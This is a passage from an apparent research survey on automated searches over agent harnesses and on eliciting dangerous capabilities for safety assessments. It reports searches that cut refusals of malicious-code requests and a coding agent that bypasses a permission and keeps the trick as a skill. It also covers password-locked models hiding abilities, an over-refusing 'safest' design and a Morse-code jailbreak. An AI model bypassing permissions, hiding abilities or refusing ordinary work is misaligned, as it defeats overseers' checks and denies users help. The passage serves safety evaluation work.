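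A search that edits the whole harness can delete safety restrictions written into it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* therefore keeps its safeguards where the agent can't change them. They include a fixed interface for running tasks, isolated sandboxes, limited network access for the meta-agent, and a scan of the run records for cheating. For deployment, the paper recommends keeping the same separation and reviewing the evolved code before use.

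### Fewer refusals after an AFlow search

Even a short, readable program may have unexpected effects. Shao and colleagues used AFlow to improve a workflow for the programming exercises in HumanEval, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the executor. The search began with a single call that writes an answer. After 20 rounds, validation accuracy had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. The final workflow generates three answers independently and has the model choose one.

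The researchers then gave the first and last workflows 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Refusals fell from 58 (36.3%) to 9 (5.6%), while the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The search had not rewarded harmful answers, and the last workflow looked innocuous.

Shao and colleagues blame the step that chooses among the answers. In their example, the agent was asked for software that sends spam. Two drafts only simulated contacting a control server, while the third tried to contact one. The model chose the third because it followed the request most completely. Choosing this way helps on ordinary programming tasks, where the most complete answer is usually the best.

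The same mechanism could explain the missing refusals. If each draft independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, so a selector that always picked code over a refusal would bring the refusal rate close to the observed 5.6%. But the executor ran at a temperature of 0.1, so the three drafts for each request were probably very similar, and selection would remove far fewer refusals if they were.

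The prompts that produce the drafts may also be partly responsible. When the researchers instructed the model to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions in the selection step, refusals rose only to 13.1%, recovering 12 of the 49 lost refusals. Either the model ignored the instruction, or in most cases none of the three drafts was a refusal. In another experiment by the same team, the same model refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests before any optimisation, ten points more than in AFlow's starting workflow, probably because the two systems present the request differently.

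Testing a hand-written workflow with three drafts and a selector would have helped separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report such a test. If refusals fell just as much with that workflow, the ensemble would be the problem, whether a person or a search had chosen it. The study also covers only one AFlow search with one executor, which refused barely a third of the requests to begin with. Nobody seems to have published a replication with 2026 models.

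A model that starts out much safer can also end up refusing fewer malicious requests, at least when the harness gives it a memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies over three rounds of work on software bugs. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while its success rate on 50 software bugs rose from 46% to 60%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9% without changing the success rate. Searches over harnesses often write lessons into memory too, as Agentic Harness Engineering did, though this study did not run such a search.

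### Does this happen in every search?

Other searches for a higher task score have not made agents less safe. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) ran one version of their search on task performance alone, and the designs it found scored slightly higher than before on a safety benchmark. Yu and colleagues studied programming agents whose code must work and resist attack, and found that optimising only for working code brought small gains in security.

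These studies measured different things. Shao and colleagues counted refusals of openly malicious requests, which a harness can easily reduce by pushing an agent harder to finish its task. Security flaws in ordinary code are more like other bugs, so a harness that makes the executor test its work may catch some of both. The effect of a search probably depends on the design it finds and the kind of safety measured, so it is worth running a separate safety test on the chosen design even if the average effect across searches turns out to be small.

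### Putting safety into the score

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission, gets a high task score and stores the trick as a skill. Later versions inherit the skill, and the task score doesn't penalize it. The paper recommends security checks when a search selects candidates.

AgentBreeder makes safety a second objective. It starts from the same seven hand-made designs as Meta Agent Search, with GPT-4o mini as the executor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent. In each of 20 rounds it does the following:

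1. It measures every new design on a capability benchmark and a safety benchmark.
2. It groups all designs so far by the similarity of their names and code.
3. In each group, it keeps the designs that no other design in the group beats on both measures.
4. It draws one or two of these at random, and the meta-agent changes one or combines two. It repeats this until it has ten new designs.

Grouping the designs preserves unusual ones that would otherwise lose to the best designs overall. The safety benchmark, SaladData, contains harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's defences. A language model judges the answers using yes-or-no questions based on the constitution of Anthropic's Claude.

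Rosser and Foerster ran three searches, each with a different capability benchmark. They also tested the finished designs on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions, to check that the agents were still helpful. The table compares their designs with step-back abstraction, which tells the model to consider the general principles first and had the highest safety score of the hand-made designs. All figures are percentages on test questions, with margins of roughly 2 to 7 points.

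| Search | Design | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | Step-back | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| | Most capable found | 79.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
| | Safest found | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Step-back | 79.2 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| | Most capable found | 85.2 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| | Safest found | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Step-back | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| | Most capable found | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
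| | Safest found | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| | Best on all three measures | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The paper reports an average safety improvement of 79.4%, with capability maintained or improved. That is a gain of about 32 points over step-back's score of 40.8. The capability claim overstates the result on DROP, where the safe design scored 62.0, about level with the weakest hand-made design and 16 points below the best. On MMLU, safety doubled without any loss of capability, but helpfulness fell by 9 points.

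In the GPQA search, the design with the highest safety score reached 95.2% largely by refusing to answer anything outside its field, and its helpfulness fell to about 50%. Rosser and Foerster caught this because they had a third benchmark, and they excluded such designs when choosing the best one. The design they chose scored only 8 points higher on safety than step-back, a much smaller gain than in the other two searches.

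Safety scores can also be unreliable. Role assignment, another of the seven hand-made designs, gave safe answers 18% of the time in one experiment and about 54% in another that used the same benchmark with the scoring reversed. The scores of the other six designs each differed by less than 8 percentage points between the two experiments. Rosser and Foerster don't explain why role assignment's score differed so much.

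AgentBreeder also has an adversarial mode, intended for testing models before release, which rewards unsafe answers. It found a design that was about as capable as some of the hand-made ones but scored worse on safety than any of them, so a capability test would not have revealed that it was less safe. Rosser and Foerster suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's defences than to strengthen them. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference from the least safe hand-made design was under 5 points and within the margins of error.

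### Keeping a search from trading safety away

Adding the two scores together lets a search give up safety for a larger gain in capability. Yu and colleagues instead look at whichever objective is furthest behind. If $f_j(H)$ is harness $H$'s score on objective $j$, $z_j$ is the best score so far on that objective and $\lambda_j$ is its weight, the search minimises

$$g(H) = \max_j\ \lambda_j\,\bigl(z_j - f_j(H)\bigr)$$

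Suppose the best scores so far are 80% for working code and 60% for secure code. Harness A scores 80% and 40%, and harness B scores 62% and 55%. A has the higher total, 120 compared with 117. But with equal weights the formula ranks B higher, because B's largest gap from the best scores is 18 points, on working code, while A's is 20 points, on security. The search uses several sets of weights at once and keeps a harness for each, which preserves different trade-offs between working and secure code.

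If 70% of programs work and 60% are secure, anywhere from 30% to 60% could be both. Yu and colleagues therefore report the share that are both working and secure as their main result. The executor never sees the attacks used to test its code. Their full system beat other harness searches by more than 10% on both benchmarks, which they attribute to a combination of features, not the formula alone. Better harnesses often improved both function and security on these benchmarks, so the two objectives conflicted less than in AgentBreeder.

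*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) first requires a harness to complete enough of its ordinary tasks, so that it can't appear safer by refusing to work. The system then searches for new attacks on the harnesses that withstood a fixed set of attacks, which guards against overfitting to that set.

### When an old safety score no longer applies

A safety test covers only the conditions its designers thought of. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly revise programs that check permissions before acting. Their main example is a program that looks up a user's permission before every action. Another version makes fewer lookups by remembering the answer until the user's access token changes, and it passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. When that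 happens, the second version keeps acting without permission.

After a change of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol performed unauthorised actions, although all had passed full safety tests before. The original, slower programs remained correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The searches optimised small components with deliberately chosen weak points, so the rates don't predict how often this happens in practice.

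The archive made the problem worse because its stored scores could keep an unsafe program in use. This happened in 22 of 48 longer searches that used the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for choosing parents, even though each of those 22 archives already contained a correct alternative. When the researchers retested the archived programs under the new conditions and continued the search, all 48 searches ended with programs that passed the updated tests, but three were still unsafe on independently written tests.

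Retesting only the program that the meta-agent would edit next didn't reduce the number of unsafe programs running, but retesting the one in use removed them all on the updated tests. Rejecting bad candidates isn't enough either, because many searches keep the current program even when it and all its proposed replacements fail. Zhang and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or stopping until one does.

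In the main experiment, programs under these rules ended up fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. Most of the efficiency gain therefore didn't depend on unsafe shortcuts. Returning to an earlier version worked well partly because the original program was known to be correct. It is much harder to establish that a whole harness is correct.

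## What does a search show about the strongest agent a model could support?

Showing that a model can't do something dangerous is harder than designing one good harness for it, because other people may later build a better agent from the same model. Automated search is one way to look for that agent before they do.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual form of such a claim, which it calls an inability argument. A red team, thinking like an attacker, lists ways the model could cause a catastrophe. It then designs "proxy tasks" that the model would have to manage before it could carry out any of them. If the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, the assessor concludes that it is safe, on the premise that fine-tuning reliably brings out a model's abilities. Attackers can change the harness as well as the weights, so the assessor also needs some reason to think that no harness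 would have let the model pass.

The harness can make a large difference to how well a model performs. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model scored 62.2%. An assessor who had tried only the simple harness would have measured just over half the score that outsiders could already reach. The best public harnesses typically used more compute or gave the model more tools, and often had knowledge of the benchmark built in.

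Elaborate harnesses probably matter less now on software tasks. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that the shell-only mini-SWE-agent reaches about 74% on the same benchmark with a frontier model. But agents gained a lot on unfamiliar games by writing their own tools, so an assessor can't assume a simple harness is enough for every task.

### How hard assessors look now

Evaluators call this work *elicitation*, which means drawing out abilities that a plain prompt doesn't reveal. The European Union's Code of Practice, released in July 2025, covers elicitation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of potential attackers.

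Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about how they tried to get the strongest performance from their leading models in these tests. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described any methods. These were repeated attempts, longer reasoning, tools, hand-made harnesses, and versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind, for example, allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. The comparison lists no automated search over agent designs. The closest practice was Anthropic's revision of prompts after analysing failures.

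The elicitation protocol of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, doesn't either. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends techniques including tools, harnesses, choosing among several answers, and debates between copies of a model. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's staff turning to a custom algorithm after a chatbot refused a request, but they were testing safeguards, not agent designs. Laboratories and institutes may also run design searches that they don't publish.

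Some developers' policies come close to requiring such a search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that mentions multi-agent setups and prompt optimisation, and that ties the effort to the attackers' resources. The reviewers gave it 75% on this point because it didn't specify those resources. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

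OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes it, the company regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three new models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. The July claim would be wrong if anyone could build an agent from one of those models that reached the threshold. The August claim needs much less evidence, because it is only that the tests left the possibility open.

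### A lower bound but no upper bound

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the harnesses that an attacker could build and afford to run, and let $S(H)$ be the true success rate of the model inside harness $H$. A search finds some harness $\hat H$, and if this is one the attacker could also build and run, then

$$S(\hat H)\ \le\ \max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} S(H)$$

The assessor wants to know the success rate of the best possible harness. A successful search gives a lower bound on this rate, because the best possible harness does at least as well as the one the search found. If the found harness solves 30 of 100 fresh tasks, for example, the assessor can be 95% confident that its true success rate, and therefore that of the best possible harness, is above about 22%. The tasks have to be fresh because of the winner's curse.

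If a search finds no good agent, the strongest agent the model could support might still score anything up to 100%. On the questions about investors and share prices, Meta Agent Search scored 20.2% with GPT-5, while a hand-written design with the same model scored 96.5%. An assessor who relied on the search would have underestimated the strongest agent's score by at least 76 points.

*The Elicitation Game* studies a more extreme version of this problem, using models deliberately trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. A search over harnesses could try thousands of candidates without finding the password, and so miss the ability. Ordinary models don't usually have passwords, but the same paper notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities long after a model's release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system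 that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a behavior people discovered only after the system's release. The report concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability.

A search can also fail because a model refuses. If the executor refuses a harmful task, every candidate scores zero, and the result doesn't measure ability. The meta-agent may also refuse to design a dangerous agent, or write a poor one. An assessor therefore needs versions of both models that will cooperate, or harmless tasks that require the same skills.

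### What sixty failures can show

A failed search does give some information about the meta-agent that ran it. Suppose the meta-agent writes 60 candidates independently, and each has the same unknown chance $p$ of passing a danger threshold. The chance that all 60 miss is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If $p$ were above about 5%, 60 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. So the assessor can say, at 95% confidence, that the next candidate from this meta-agent has less than about a 5% chance of passing. When every candidate fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of candidates, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failures and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

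Even this bound is weaker than it seems. If $p$ were 4.9%, an attacker who ran the same search for another 60 candidates would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. Noisy scores weaken the bound further. If a candidate that is truly above the threshold has only a 50% chance of scoring above it, 60 misses are compatible with nearly 10% of candidates being above the threshold.

The calculation also covers only what this meta-agent writes with these instructions and this starting material, not what a person or a newer model would write. Meta-agents have improved quickly, so a bound calculated from one year's model may be of little use the next year.

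The biggest problem is that the candidates may not be independent. When the meta-agent reads an archive of earlier candidates, it copies their ideas and mistakes, so 60 candidates may amount to only a few separate attempts. In one search over agents for simulated buildings, six rounds ended with identical scores. The safe approach is to count the whole search as one attempt. If three separate searches all fail, the same formula with 3 in place of 60 shows only that a fourth has less than a 63% chance of succeeding.

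Independent candidates allow a precise statistical statement, but a meta-agent that can read full records of earlier runs may well find the better designs the assessor is looking for. I would use most of the budget on the second kind of search and repeat it from scratch a few times, because a good lower bound is more useful than a precise statement about a weak meta-agent.

Evaluators can allow for the missing upper bound by lowering the score that triggers a warning. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends adding a safety margin for later improvements, including those by outsiders who steal the weights. A search can help set the margin. If a modest search raises the score by 15 points, a model that falls 5 points short of the threshold in a simple harness is not safely below it.

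### Which gains count towards danger?

A designer wants an agent that beats simple methods at equal compute. For an assessor, it doesn't matter whether the higher score came from a clever design or plain repetition, as long as an attacker could afford to run the agent. Ding and colleagues split a gain into extra compute, overfitting and a remainder. An assessor would count the compute part in full but leave out overfitting, because exploiting a shortcut in the benchmark won't help with a real attack.

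Repeated attempts help an attacker most when they can tell which one worked. A person trying to break into a computer usually finds out immediately, so a task counts as solved if any attempt works. Someone with ten different plans for a physical process may have to carry out each of them, at great expense, to learn which is right, and so may do little better than with a single attempt.

The choice of measure can change how much a search seems to have achieved. Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness with Claude Opus 5 as the meta-agent and much weaker executors. On LawBench, where the task is to predict criminal charges, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success by 25 points, to 16 points above that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model six times the size, in the original harness. With 64 attempts per case, however, the share of cases the small model solved at least once rose only 3 points,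 from 53% to 56%, compared with 60% for the large model. Someone would also need an answer key to pick out the correct attempts.

But repeated attempts can't replace every change to the harness. On one HotpotQA question about a film's producer, the original harness reused the question as its second search query and never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the right name and answered correctly in 122 of 128 attempts. An assessor who only reran the original harness would have concluded that the model couldn't answer the question, when the cause was one bad line of code in the harness.

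Kim and colleagues also report an apparent ceiling. One search produced 40 harnesses for Qwen3-8B, and on hard HotpotQA questions all of them scored below the larger Qwen3-32B at every number of attempts. A new search with more hard questions raised single-attempt success on them from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%, compared with 78.0% for the larger model. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, which would make the gap two questions. All 40 candidates also came from one run of one meta-agent. The experiment is decent evidence that this kind of search mostly helps a model succeed more often on questions it can already solve, but it doesn't rule out a harness that would let the small model close the gap.

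### Whose ability is it?

A strong meta-agent can write its own knowledge into the harness. The ALFWorld program won 93% of new games without ever calling its executor, the small Qwen model it was supposed to help, so the score reflects Claude Opus 4.8's knowledge of the game rather than Qwen's ability. People can also build their knowledge into a harness by hand. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters on a program with nine planted security flaws. With hand-made aids in the harness, the system found all nine. Without them, it found none that a crash test could confirm, though this result comes from a single test program.

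Assessors can avoid the problem by using the same model as both designer and executor, as *Self-Harness* (2026) does. Any gain then comes from what the model already knows and what it learns from the tests. However, the search is weaker and may miss designs that an attacker with access to a better model would find. Running both versions would separate what the model can achieve alone from what it can achieve with a better model's help. A quick check is to run the winning harness with a much weaker executor. If the score barely falls, the ability is mostly in the harness's code.

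Such code can still be dangerous, because once someone has published a harness that handles the hard part of a task, anyone can run it with a cheap model. Conclusions should then be about the harness and model together, and restricting the executor alone would do little good.

### A small search on hacking puzzles

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) included a design search in a risk assessment and compared it with other ways of using the same compute. None of the seven earlier assessments it lists had refined the agent's workflow. Those seven include OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their own models and a joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1.

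The tasks were puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. To solve each one, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers used 54 puzzles for development and 36 for testing. The executor was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model that is now old. The search followed Meta Agent Search and used the same Qwen model as the meta-agent, because a stronger outside model would have made it unclear where the risk came from. The table shows the average number of test puzzles left unsolved.

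| Method | Unsolved at first | Unsolved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent attempts | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, revising the prompt after each failure | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| New workflow from the search, one attempt | 16.2 | 13.2 |

The starting numbers differ slightly because the researchers estimated them in different ways. The new workflow solved three more puzzles, or about 8% of the test set, while a second try with the old workflow solved 3.6 more. The workflow in the table came from the second round of the search, and one from the ninth round did no better, leaving 13.4 puzzles unsolved.

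Workflow refinement was also expensive. The researchers set a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a total cost of less than $36. That allowed up to 33 plain attempts at the test set, but at most three after a workflow search. Each round of the search took about two hours, so the budget covered only two or three new workflows, far fewer than in the original experiments by Hu and colleagues. Revising the prompt between attempts was the best use of the eight hours, raising success by more than 40% from a starting rate of 58%.

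This comparison spreads the cost of the whole search over only 36 puzzles. An attacker with thousands of targets would pay for the search once and use the workflow on all of them. Repeated attempts also require a system that the attacker can reset or copy. If a failed attempt leaves lasting changes, the attacker may get only one try, and solving three more of the 36 puzzles then matters more.

The records of failed runs suggest that the search mainly fixed a formatting problem, which a person could probably have fixed in less time. Replies that the harness couldn't read had caused 2.9 failures on average, and with the new workflow they caused none. Failures from running out of turns rose from 7.3 to 9.4. The search's meta-agent was weak and saw only accuracy scores, so the study is poor evidence about what a coding agent with full records could find in 2026. It does support the researchers'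 more basic advice to keep increasing the number of attempts and turns until success stops rising, and to show that it has.

### What a report of such a search should state

An assessor should write down the threshold, the budget and the stopping rule before the search begins, because it is easy to stop early after a reassuring result. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. The winning harness may be too dangerous to publish, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods of eliciting dangerous abilities can be sensitive to share. The following details are mostly safe to publish, and readers need them to judge how thorough the search was.

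- *The search space.* The report should state what the candidates could change, which tools and ready-made parts people supplied, and where the search started. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) argues for describing harnesses as carefully as models. It also suggests giving results for several levels of help, from an open instruction to a fully scripted procedure.
- *The meta-agent.* This includes the model, its instructions, what it could read about earlier candidates, and whether it refused any of the work. If it is stronger than the executor, the report should say how much of the solution ended up in the code.
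- *The budget.* The cost of the search and the cost per task belong in separate figures, along with the number of attempts and whether the agent could check its answers. A reader can then compare each with what a particular attacker could afford. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve harnesses, fixes the budget and scores the result on held-out tasks.
- *The noise in the scores.* Readers need the number of tasks, the number of runs per candidate and the standard error, as well as the winner's score on fresh tasks. Candidates that fell just short of the threshold deserve a second test.
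- *The best score so far after each candidate.* If this curve is still rising when the money runs out, a larger search would probably have found something better. A flat curve is weaker evidence, since the search may just be repeating itself. The curve should use retested scores, since the winner's curse alone can make it rise.
- *Independent reruns.* Each one should start from the original archive and have its own final score. If five searches end at 20, 22, 21, 19 and 48%, the strongest known agent scores 48%, and the average of 26% is irrelevant to the danger. The spread also shows that four of the five searches missed a much better design, so a sixth might find a better one still.
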